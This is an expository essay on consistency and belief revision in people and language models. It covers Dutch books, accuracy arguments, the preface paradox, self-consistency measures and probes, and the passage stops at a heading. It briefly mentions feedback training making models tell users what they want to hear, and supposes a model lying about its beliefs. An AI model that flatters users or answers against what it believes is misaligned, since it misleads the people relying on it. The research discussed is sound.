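# Self-consistency and belief revision in people and language models

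## What it means for beliefs to be consistent

Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs, either to take in new information or to remove a conflict among existing beliefs. Logicians and philosophers have worked out rules for how reasoners should do this. Psychologists study how people do it, and computer scientists now study much the same questions in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Much of this work assumes that beliefs are under constant pressure to agree with one another and that a reasoner who finds a contradiction has to give something up. Whether that assumption is right depends partly on what "agree" means, and people use the word in several senses.

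### Three beliefs about Princeton

The philosopher David Lewis described three beliefs he once held about the town of Princeton. He thought that the train tracks ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the tracks and the street were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together. For example, the tracks and the street could be parallel if both ran north–south. But all three could not be true, because by "roughly" Lewis meant "to within 20 degrees". The first two beliefs imply that the tracks and the street are at least 50 degrees apart, while the third implies that they are at most 20 degrees apart.

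Each of the three was a full belief, meaning that Lewis took the claim to be true without attaching a degree of confidence to it. A set of full beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains this using possible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might be, complete in every respect relevant to the question. A set is consistent when at least one possible world makes every member true. Consistency is a property of the whole set, so checking Lewis's beliefs one or two at a time would have revealed no fault.

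Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how a careful thinker like Lewis could act on all three beliefs. When someone asks him which way is north, Lewis points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. In either place, he tells visitors that the street and the railway run parallel, some way apart, and he sets out at right angles to get from one to the other. One of the beliefs explains each habit, but no single consistent map of the town explains them all. Egan takes this as a reason to think that belief is fragmented, meaning that a person stores beliefs in separate groups, uses the groups in different situations and seldom compares them. A theorist who insists that each person has only one map has to say that some of Lewis's behaviour is not really guided by belief.

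Lewis's beliefs also lacked deductive closure, meaning that he did not believe everything that followed logically from them. He believed that the tracks ran north–south and that the street was parallel to them, but when he stood on the street he did not believe that it ran north–south. This lack of closure kept him from believing every claim, since in standard logic every claim follows from a contradiction. To meet the demand of closure, a person would have to see every consequence of her beliefs at once, including every theorem of logic, and philosophers who build closure into their models know that they are describing an ideal.

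### Degrees of belief

People also hold beliefs with different strengths, and a credence is that strength expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences cannot be true or false together as full beliefs can, so they are held to a different standard, probabilistic coherence, which means obeying the three axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is below 0, and a claim that is true in every possible world has a credence of 1. Also, if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

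Suppose that Lewis notices the clash, is sure that exactly one of his three beliefs is wrong, and has no idea which. He gives each a one-third chance of being wrong, so his credence in each is 2/3. These credences are coherent. A credence of 0.9 in each would not be, because the chances of error he assigns would then add up to only 0.3, and for claims that cannot all be true they must add up to at least 1. A reasoner can therefore properly be fairly confident of every claim in a set that cannot all be true, though full belief in all of them would be inconsistent.

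One popular proposal for how the two kinds of belief connect is the Lockean thesis, on which believing something fully means having a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the doubting Lewis again fully believes all three claims, which can't all be true, even though nothing is wrong with his credences. A higher threshold avoids the contradiction in this case, but the philosopher Henry Kyburg used the example of a lottery to show that the same problem arises with a large enough set of claims at any threshold short of certainty.

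Credences also have a standard revision rule, called conditionalization. When a reasoner becomes certain of a claim, their new credence in any other claim should equal their old credence in both claims together, divided by their old credence in the claim they learned. Suppose a map convinces Lewis that Nassau Street runs east–west. His credence that the tracks run north–south falls from 2/3 to 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or 1/2, and so does his credence that the street and tracks are parallel. With the threshold at 0.6, he stops believing both claims, even though he already believed what the map showed. New information can therefore lead to revision without contradicting the old beliefs.

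### Explanatory coherence

"Coherence" also has a second, looser meaning. Explanatory coherence is how well beliefs support and explain one another, and consistent beliefs can lack it. The beliefs that Nassau Street runs east–west, that whales are mammals and that Tuesday follows Monday are consistent but have nothing to do with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example of beliefs that do cohere in this sense: John was at the scene of a robbery, John owns a gun of the type that the robber used, and John paid a large sum into his bank the next day. None follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely given the others, and a single story accounts for all of them.

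Coherence has proved hard to measure. The philosopher C. I. Lewis counted a set of beliefs as coherent if each belief is made more probable by the rest taken together. In 1985, Laurence BonJour made logical consistency a necessary condition. He also held that inferential links between beliefs make a system more coherent, while unexplained anomalies and division into largely unconnected subsystems make it less so. By that last criterion, David Lewis's separate maps of Princeton would have made his beliefs less coherent even if the maps had never conflicted. But BonJour gave no way of weighing these factors against each other, so his account does not settle which of two systems is more coherent when one has more links and the other has fewer anomalies. And if the number of links is what counts, a large system will tend to rank above a small one simply because of its size.

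### Should, do, and does it help?

When someone holds conflicting beliefs, we can ask whether they should remove the conflict, whether people in their position do remove it, and whether removing it would make their beliefs truer. Talk of a "pressure" toward consistency tends to conflate these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

The first two clearly differ for credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the theory of subjective probability does not accurately describe how people behave, and treats it as a theory of how they ought to behave. Psychologists can therefore find that people break the axioms without refuting the theory. Nor does a proof that incoherent credences are defective show that anyone avoids them. Lewis's case shows how a person might fall short without being perverse, because nothing in his daily life required him to use all three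 beliefs at once.

Consistent beliefs can still be false, as the Princeton case shows. At least one of Lewis's three beliefs is false, and he can restore consistency by dropping any one of them. If exactly one is false, dropping it leaves him with two true beliefs, but dropping either of the others removes a true belief and keeps the false one. If more than one is false, he will still have a false belief whichever one he drops. So at least two of the three choices leave him believing something false, and he may well end up with a smaller share of true beliefs than he started with.

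Philosophers have long raised a general form of this objection to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by its fit with the believer's other beliefs. They argue that for any coherent system there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it, and that fit among beliefs need not be evidence about the world. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience. C. I. Lewis compared them to witnesses in court, whose agreement can justify a verdict even if no single witness's testimony would be enough. On a cautious reading, agreement can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility, but cannot make beliefs credible if they have none to begin with. A compass would have helped David Lewis more than any amount of reflection on how his three beliefs fitted together.

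### How a language model comes by its answers

The same questions arise for language models. Here, a model's "belief" means a stable disposition to answer and act as if a claim were true, whether or not the model has a mind.

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, it picks one of these, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training.

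Most of the training is pretraining. The developer runs the model over a large body of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. The model learns to continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France" because that continuation fits many documents, not because anyone entered the fact individually. The documents also contain mistakes, fiction and people contradicting each other, and the model learns to continue those too.

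Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In the notation of *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the response y after the input x. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over all the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of being given example answers by the developer. A reward function scores these responses, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or, in a field like mathematics, from an automatic check.

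Both methods usually score each response independently of the model's responses to other inputs. For example, an answer about Nassau Street gets the same score whatever the model has answered about the train tracks. Pres and colleagues argue for a different kind of training for this reason, though they accept that a flexible enough model, trained on data with enough coverage, might give consistent answers anyway.

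A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the user's messages, any documents supplied with them, and whatever the model has written so far. A user who types that the Princeton tracks run northeast has changed the context. The model may answer accordingly for the rest of the conversation, but its old answer will return in a new conversation that doesn't include the remark. Changing the answer in every conversation requires changing the weights. So "the model revised its belief" can refer to a change in context or a change in weights, and we can learn little about one from experiments on the other.

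### Four kinds of self-consistency

Self-consistency means that a reasoner's beliefs or answers agree with one another, whether or not they are true. Researchers apply the term to language models in at least four ways.

| Agreement across | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated samples | In five separate conversations the model gets the question "Which way does Nassau Street run?" and answers "east–west" each time. |
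| Reworded questions | It gives that answer again to "What is the compass direction of Nassau Street?" |
| Logically related questions | It answers that the street runs east–west and the tracks north–south, and also that the two are not parallel. |
| Its own earlier text | Having written "east–west" at the start of a long reply, it does not write "north–south" near the end. |

Repeated samples from a language model can differ because it picks words with some randomness. A simple measure of consistency is the share of pairs of samples that agree. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a study in which models turned engineering requirements into logical formulas, used five runs for each requirement, giving ten pairs. If four runs match and one does not, six pairs agree and the score is 0.6.

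"Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique for drawing many samples from a model and keeping the most common answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) used it on medical questions, with 20 samples per question for most models. The technique yields a single answer whether the vote is 20 to 0 or 11 to 9, but on the pairwise measure a 20-to-0 vote scores 1 and an 11-to-9 vote scores about 0.48. Using the technique therefore doesn't mean that the model's answers were consistent.

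Rewording a question is a harder test of consistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy changed only modestly from one wording to another, but models switched between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, with mismatch rates that reached more than 23%. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model on average gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70–85% of questions, and two, three or even four different answers to the rest.

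*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found more reassuring results when it compared the wording and content of free-form responses from 42 models. Average similarity was 0.821 among responses to one prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases of it, a gap of only 0.04. But responses can be very similar and still contradict each other, as when two paragraphs about Nassau Street differ only in the compass direction they give.

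Faghih and colleagues also noticed that a model which fails on one wording often succeeds on another, and they concluded that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. People do this too. Egan describes a woman who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. If belief has to be a single state, either present or absent, there is no good answer to what she "really" believed before she heard either question.

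Answers to logically related questions should differ in the right way, and someone has to work out what that way is. Pres and colleagues imagine training a model to accept the false claim that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then also reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. This example tests only two statements, and Lewis's beliefs would have passed every test of that size. Pres and colleagues' definition also covers larger groups of questions, but the number of groups to check grows very quickly with their size.

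Agreement with earlier text works differently from the other kinds of consistency. In the other comparisons, each answer can start from a fresh context, so any agreement has to come from the weights. Within one reply, the model's earlier sentences are part of its input, so it can agree with them by repeating what they say. If a model is evenly split on which way Nassau Street runs, it might pick a direction more or less by chance in its opening sentence and keep to it for ten paragraphs. Each such reply would be internally consistent, but half of the replies would contradict the other half.

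## Why a reasoner ought to be consistent, and how far

Anyone who fully believes two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them, which is a reason to want consistency. Credences need a different argument, because they aren't true or false. Someone whose credence is 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't has broken the axioms of probability, which require the two to add up to 1. To explain what is wrong with this, philosophers have appealed mainly to the bets she would accept and to how far her credences are from the truth.

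### Bets that are sure to lose

Frank Ramsey mentioned the betting argument in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti took it up in 1937. Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A person with a credence of 0.6 in rain should think 60 cents a fair price for the bet and be willing to buy or sell it at that price. If she also has a credence of 0.6 that it will stay dry, she should pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it does. A bookmaker who sells her both bets collects $1.20. Exactly one bet will win, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If both her credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could instead buy the two bets from her for 80 cents, and she would again lose 20 cents when she paid out $1 on the winning bet.

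The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that someone whose prices break any of the axioms is open to a Dutch book. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved a converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. The argument depends on this converse, because the threat of loss would give nobody a reason to be coherent if coherent people were just as exposed.

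But she can refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker. She might even profit. If the bookmaker buys both bets from her at 60 cents each, she takes in $1.20 and pays out $1.00. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book" and points out that, by parallel reasoning, people should break the axioms. He repairs the original argument by having people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, though an incoherent person could still end up on the winning side. The argument also assumes that anyone who would accept each of two bets separately would accept both together, which is often untrue. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse both together.

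Many defenders therefore treat the lost money as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. Together, the two bets on the weather are worth exactly $1, but our forecaster values them at $1.20 when she prices them one at a time, so she has put two values on the same thing. Ramsey made a similar point when he said that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were offered to her. This explanation doesn't cover every case, though. Someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it. She breaks the axioms, at least in versions that require certainty about every necessary truth, but she hasn't given two values to the same thing.

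In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), David Christensen tried to remove monetary loss from the argument altogether. He suggested that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" is a fault much like believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". He still used bets, but only as bets that credences justify as fair, whether or not anyone places them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that credences justify a bet only in combination with what a person wants, so the fault can't lie in the credences alone. It concludes that, under idealized assumptions about how credences guide the evaluation of options, incoherence is a defect in that evaluation. This leaves open whether incoherent credences are irrational in someone who never uses them that way.

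### Credences that are sure to be further from the truth

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that does not rely on bets. The ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood, so we can measure the inaccuracy of a set of credences by squaring each one's distance from its ideal and adding the results. If it rains, the error of our forecaster's credences is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)², or 0.16 + 0.36, which is 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each claim, the error would be 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.50, in either case. She could therefore be sure of reducing her error by switching to 0.5 in each, even with no evidence about the weather.

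One option dominates another when it is better however the world turns out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), for a wide class of error measures, every incoherent set of credences has some coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set as long as the list of claims stays fixed.

A coherent person can still be less accurate than an incoherent one. Credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain are coherent, but if it rains their error is 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent pair. The theorem guarantees only that, for each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set would have done better.

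The argument also depends a good deal on squaring the distances. If we add up the plain distances instead, the pair 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.0 whether or not it rains, and so does the pair 0.5 and 0.5, so neither dominates. Defenders of the argument reject the plain measure because, under it, a person with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects a smaller error from a credence of 1 (0.4 on average) than from her own (0.48). To minimize her expected error, she would have to become certain with no new evidence. Defenders accept only "strictly proper" measures, such as squared error, under which anyone with coherent credences expects her own to do best. Critics might reply that favoring coherent credences in this way from the start assumes some of what the argument is meant to prove.

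The argument also assumes that we should never choose a dominated option, which is reasonable only if the choice doesn't affect the facts. Philosophers have imagined a mind-reader who controls whether a claim is true. He makes it true for anyone whose credences are exactly 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation. For everyone else, he makes it false if their credence in it is above 0.5, and true otherwise. Only someone who holds the incoherent pair can be accurate here. Joyce accepts that in such cases the rule against dominated options fails and the incoherent credences are the rational ones.

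Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a more everyday worry about evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under squared error, every pair that dominates hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7. The sensible correction is surely to keep 0.7 for heads and lower tails to 0.3, but the new pair doesn't dominate the old one, because its error is larger if the coin lands tails (0.98 against 0.65). So being dominated shows that something is wrong with her credences, but the pairs that dominate them are a poor guide to what should replace them.

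A reasoner can also reduce her total error simply by having fewer opinions. If she assigns 0.5 to both "rain" and "no rain", dropping her opinion about "no rain" halves her total error to 0.25. Averaging the error over all her opinions doesn't solve the problem, since someone whose only opinion was certainty in a single logical truth would have an average error of zero. We can use accuracy arguments of this kind to compare different answers to the same questions, but not to decide which questions to have opinions about.

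### The author who expects mistakes

For full beliefs, the same method supports consistency only up to a point. Suppose each true belief earns 1 point, each false belief loses 1.5, and having no opinion scores 0. Someone who believes two claims that can't both be true scores at most 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, and would do better to believe neither. But Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton score 2 − 1.5, or +0.5, if exactly one of them is false. Under these rules, believing a claim raises the expected score if its probability is above 0.6, which amounts to a Lockean threshold. A larger penalty for false beliefs raises the threshold, but inconsistent beliefs about a large enough version of Kyburg's lottery can still score above 0, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no dominance argument supports consistency for sets of every size.

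*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a familiar case of inconsistent beliefs. An author believes every statement in her book. Readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one will contain mistakes too. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the body of the book is true, the preface is false. Still, both the statements and the preface seem quite reasonable.

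Suppose, for example, that the book makes 100 independent claims and the author's credence in each is 0.99. Her credence that all of them are true should then be 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 0.37, and her credence that at least one is false should be about 0.63. Like the doubting Lewis, she becomes inconsistent only when she turns these credences into full beliefs.

Makinson distinguished the claim that each belief is rational from the claim that the whole set is rational. He argued that the example shows only the first, and that the paradox comes from mistaking it for the second. He accepted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the author's set of beliefs is not rational and that she must change it.

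No way of removing the inconsistency seems to improve her beliefs. She could drop the admission in the preface, but all her experience supports it. If she instead stopped believing one of the 100 claims, say the last, her remaining beliefs would be consistent, but together they would imply that the last claim is false, when she has every reason to be almost certain that it is true. To avoid implying anything so unlikely about any claim, she would have to stop believing a large part of the book. If she wants true beliefs and few false ones, she should probably keep the inconsistency.

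### What logic leaves open

A central theme in Gilbert Harman's work is that even where consistency is worth having, logic does not determine how to achieve it. *Change in View* (Harman, 1986) identifies the principles of reasoning with principles for revising beliefs and intentions, and distinguishes these from the principles of logic. Harman had already given his reasons in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Although "p" and "if p then q" together imply q, it does not follow that a person who believes the first two should come to believe q. If q is absurd, she should probably give up one of the beliefs that led to it. Both responses leave her consistent, so logic gives no grounds for choosing between them.

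Often she should do neither, because q isn't worth thinking about. Anyone's beliefs imply endless trivialities, and Harman thought it would be irrational to fill a finite memory with them. He distinguished explicit beliefs from the implicit ones that obviously follow from them, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002. People can have any number of implicit beliefs without filling their memory, but they should add to their explicit ones only when there is some point in doing so. On this account, deductive closure isn't even an ideal to aim for.

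Harman also denied that a reasoner must always remove a contradiction she has noticed. She may see no easy way to do it and lack the time or ability to find the best one. In that case she should, at least sometimes, live with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated from her other beliefs. He thought most people should treat philosophical paradoxes this way. He saw reasoning as balancing coherence against conservatism, the policy of changing beliefs only for a positive reason and then as little as possible. Removing every inconsistency may require giving up too many beliefs.

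Harman allowed that "avoid inconsistency" might hold other things being equal, and that this might give logic a special role in reasoning. But people should also avoid believing what they know to be physically or chemically impossible, and nobody concludes from this that chemistry is a theory of reasoning. He still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special connection with reasoning.

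### Is coherence a requirement of its own?

If consistency has exceptions, we might ask whether it is a separate requirement or only a by-product of following the evidence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point to a debate on this question that includes Niko Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* (2005) and Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021). Kolodny is sceptical that coherence makes any demand of its own. Evidence can't adequately support both of two contradictory claims, so a person who believes both has gone against the evidence at least once, and on this view that is her only mistake. Worsnip argues that coherence, which he calls structural rationality, is a distinct requirement.

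In Worsnip's favour, we don't need to know anything about someone's evidence to tell that she has gone wrong if her beliefs contradict each other. But that may not show that the contradiction is a separate mistake. If two witnesses contradict each other, we know that one of them is wrong before we hear the rest of the case, and nobody would count the contradiction as a mistake on top of the false testimony.

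The preface case helps show how the two positions differ. The author's evidence supports each of her 100 claims and also the admission that one of them is false. If rationality requires only following the evidence, she has nothing to correct. If it also requires consistency across sets of this size, she must believe less than her evidence supports. This seems a serious drawback, and it counts against a general requirement of consistency for full beliefs, though not against a narrower one that covers pairs of contradictory claims or credences.

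### Is closer always better?

No human reasoner is perfectly coherent, so we need to know whether becoming less incoherent helps. Julia Staffel, who develops a theory of degrees of rationality in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that it does if the reasoner approaches coherence in the right way. The forecaster's credences show why the approach matters.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss on the two $1 bets | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
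|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | $0.10 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving her credences in rain and no rain from 0.6 each to 0.55 each reduces her error whether or not it rains. Moving them to 0.9 and 0.2 instead nearly triples her error if the day stays dry. Both moves halve her sure loss and her incoherence, measured by how far her credences add up to more than 1. Only a move more or less straight towards the nearest coherent credences is guaranteed to make her more accurate, and a person who adjusts her beliefs until they stop conflicting may not move in that direction.

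### A minimum for having beliefs at all

Some philosophers think that having beliefs requires some consistency. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) attributes this view to Donald Davidson, who held that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs form a largely coherent system. Suppose a visitor to Princeton says that Nassau Street runs east–west, then that it runs north–south, then that it isn't a street, and acts on none of these remarks. We would eventually stop asking which of them he believes and conclude that he was reciting or joking, or didn't understand the words.

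Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) sets a weaker requirement, designed for creatures with limited memory and time. To count as having beliefs, an agent must draw some of the appropriate inferences from them and remove some of the contradictions that arise, but it need not do so in every case. Lewis easily meets this requirement, since each of his beliefs about Princeton guided what he did and he resolved the contradiction once he noticed it.

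If Davidson and Cherniak are right, some consistency is unavoidable for anything that has beliefs. But this can't show that any particular contradiction must be resolved, because a believer can meet the minimum and still hold many contradictions. Cherniak's condition is also vague about how much consistency is enough. Perhaps it has to be, since there may be no sharp line between having very confused beliefs and having none.

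### Do the norms apply to language models?

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because no such standard applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues call such things "arational", and they argue that some language models are arational too, while the standard does apply to others.

They argue that a state is a belief only if truth is part of the standard by which it counts as correct. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. The internal states of a model that has had only pretraining have a different standard, because pretraining adjusts them to predict text. Such a model may well build up an internal picture of the world, and the picture may even be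 accurate, but the picture only has to help with prediction, and a simpler, false one might help more. The text the model has to predict is also full of contradictions, so a demand for consistency would go against what the model is supposed to do. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts.

Fine-tuning can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, training favours internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth can become part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think the same might happen if a model received images of its surroundings from a camera, or if its developer trained it on text chosen for being true. Text that just happened to be true would not be enough. Once the states aim at truth, they can be beliefs, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. The accuracy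 argument for coherent credences then applies to the model as it does to a person.

For that argument the model needs credences, and its probabilities are for words, not claims. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at the probabilities of its possible replies. The probability of "yes" alone would be too low a figure, because the model might say "sure" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting. This is still too low if the model might also avoid the question. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting too, and define the credence as assent divided by assent plus dissent:

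cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether Nassau Street runs east–west, and its probability is 0.45 of answering yes, 0.15 of answering no and 0.40 of saying that it can't help. Its credence that the street runs east–west is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. A reply such as "I am quite sure" counts the same as a plain yes, because whether a model's expressed confidence matches its credence is a separate question.

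The formula doesn't guarantee that the credences are coherent. If the same model were asked whether the street does *not* run east–west, it might get a credence of 0.4, which would make the total 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues want to allow this, since a definition that forced the two numbers to add up to 1 could never reveal a fault in the model. But a model that tends to say "yes" to any question would also get a high credence in both a claim and its negation, and we might doubt whether it believes either.

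They also accept that the formula measures only revealed belief, meaning belief as it appears in a model's answers. If a model could lie, that is, answer contrary to what it believes, the formula would give the wrong credence. To detect such a lie, we would need a way to find out what the model believes apart from what it writes, and they leave open whether there is one.

They also don't think that conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences, applies to the models of 2024. Conditionalizing requires evidence, and they argue that it's unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. When a developer changes a model's beliefs by further training, the model isn't responding to reasons, though its resulting beliefs should still be consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein are a little more open to norms for revising beliefs. They note that a model can learn from its context,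 and suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some stability in its beliefs over a single conversation.

### Testing the argument from function

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a model has no beliefs because all it does is predict text. That argument confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. They point out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time. A model might likewise track the truth as a means of predicting text.

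Hofweber and colleagues could agree with all of this. They grant that a pretrained model may contain accurate representations, and claim only that being false wouldn't count against those representations. But the comparison with evolution is still a problem for them. If the standard for a system's internal states is set by what the system was designed or selected for, human beliefs should count as correct when they help people have descendants. A natural reply is that evolution favoured our beliefs partly because true ones were useful, and that this is enough to make truth their standard. The same reply could be made for a pretrained model, since training may have favoured some states because accurate ones helped with prediction.

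Predicting inconsistent text also doesn't necessarily exempt a model from the need to be consistent. A historian can study two chronicles that contradict each other, predict how each will continue, and still hold consistent beliefs about who claimed what. A model that predicts contradictory documents could in principle do the same.

And fine-tuning may not direct a model toward truth as cleanly as the argument requires. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback might train a model to match what its raters believe. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. Raters disagree with one another and are individually inconsistent, so a model that aimed to please them would face much the same conflict as one that aimed to predict the internet.

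Hofweber and colleagues think two standards apply to a fine-tuned model: truthfulness, from fine-tuning, and reproducing its training text, from pretraining. If the model contradicts itself, it may have failed at truthfulness or succeeded at reproducing that text, and its answers alone can't show which. The researchers suggest training models on text whose consistency they control.

The accuracy argument may not depend on what a model's internal states are for. If people use a model's answers to find out what is true, its incoherent credences serve them worse than some coherent alternative would. Users and developers therefore have a reason to want coherence, in a pretrained model as much as in a fine-tuned one. This doesn't settle whether the model itself is irrational.

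### When is a model's internal state like a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein take a more practical approach, and ask what an internal state would have to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. Researchers look for such states with probes, small separate programs that read a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and try to work out whether the model represents the sentence as true. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

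- *Accuracy*: on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the state is mostly right.
- *Coherence*: the state obeys logic and probability well enough, stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
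- *Use*: the model relies on the state in producing its output, so that tampering with it makes the output worse.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. The same researchers had earlier re-examined a probe from 2023 that was more than 80% accurate on common facts but had been tested only on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe trained to find a coherent pattern might pick out what most Westerners believe, or what is true and easy to check online, since these can be roughly as coherent as the truth.

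Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that a model's beliefs might fail to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein, like Davidson, instead hold that a state too far from coherent would not be much like a belief. On their account, a thoroughly inconsistent model has no beliefs to correct, and the demand for consistency applies only to models that already come fairly close to meeting it.

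## How contradictions are found or missed

A reasoner has to find a contradiction before they can remove it. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton conflicted all along, and he only had to think of them together to see it. But people have thousands of beliefs, and the number of ways they can conflict grows much faster than the number of beliefs.

### Too many combinations

Someone who compares 1,000 beliefs two at a time has 499,500 pairs to check. She would still miss a conflict like Lewis's, because any two of his three beliefs could be true together. To catch conflicts among three beliefs, she would have to check another 166 million groups. Checking groups of three would still miss the contradiction in Makinson's example. If his author makes 100 independent claims and admits in the preface that one is false, the contradiction appears only when someone considers all 101 beliefs at once.

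A more systematic method is to check every possibility with a truth table. Suppose a person's beliefs combine n simple claims, each of which could be true or false whatever the others are. The table has 2ⁿ rows, one for each combination of true and false claims, and the beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Ten simple claims need 1,024 rows, and 20 need just over a million.

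Christopher Cherniak, whose *Minimal Rationality* asks believers to remove only some of their contradictions, showed how quickly checking beliefs with a truth table becomes impractical. He imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and runs for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. It could not finish the table for 138 simple claims. That table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and each further claim would double the number. In 20 billion years, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, the computer would check about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ rows, a third of the table.

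Some contradictions can be found without a truth table. A person who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't can see the problem without considering her other beliefs. But no known method can quickly check every set of beliefs for consistency. Computer scientists call this general problem satisfiability, and in 1971 Stephen Cook proved that it is what they now call NP-complete. If a set of beliefs is consistent, anyone who is shown a row of the truth table that makes them all true can confirm this quickly, but finding that row can be hard. A fast method for every case of satisfiability would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to confirm, including many that people have failed to solve quickly. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists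 think that no method this fast exists for satisfiability, but nobody has proved it.

Cook's result concerns methods that must work in every case, and many cases are easy. For example, fast methods exist when each belief links at most two simple claims, as "if it rains, the match is off" does. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on problems with many thousands of simple claims, so 138 is not a practical limit. A reasoner might also use a quick method that finds most contradictions but misses a few.

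For some beliefs, checking consistency is even harder than Cherniak's example suggests. If beliefs can use "all" and "some" freely, work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can determine for every set of beliefs whether the set is consistent, however much computing power it has. A norm that required reasoners to find every contradiction would therefore be impossible to follow, unlike Cherniak's norm.

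### Credences as market prices

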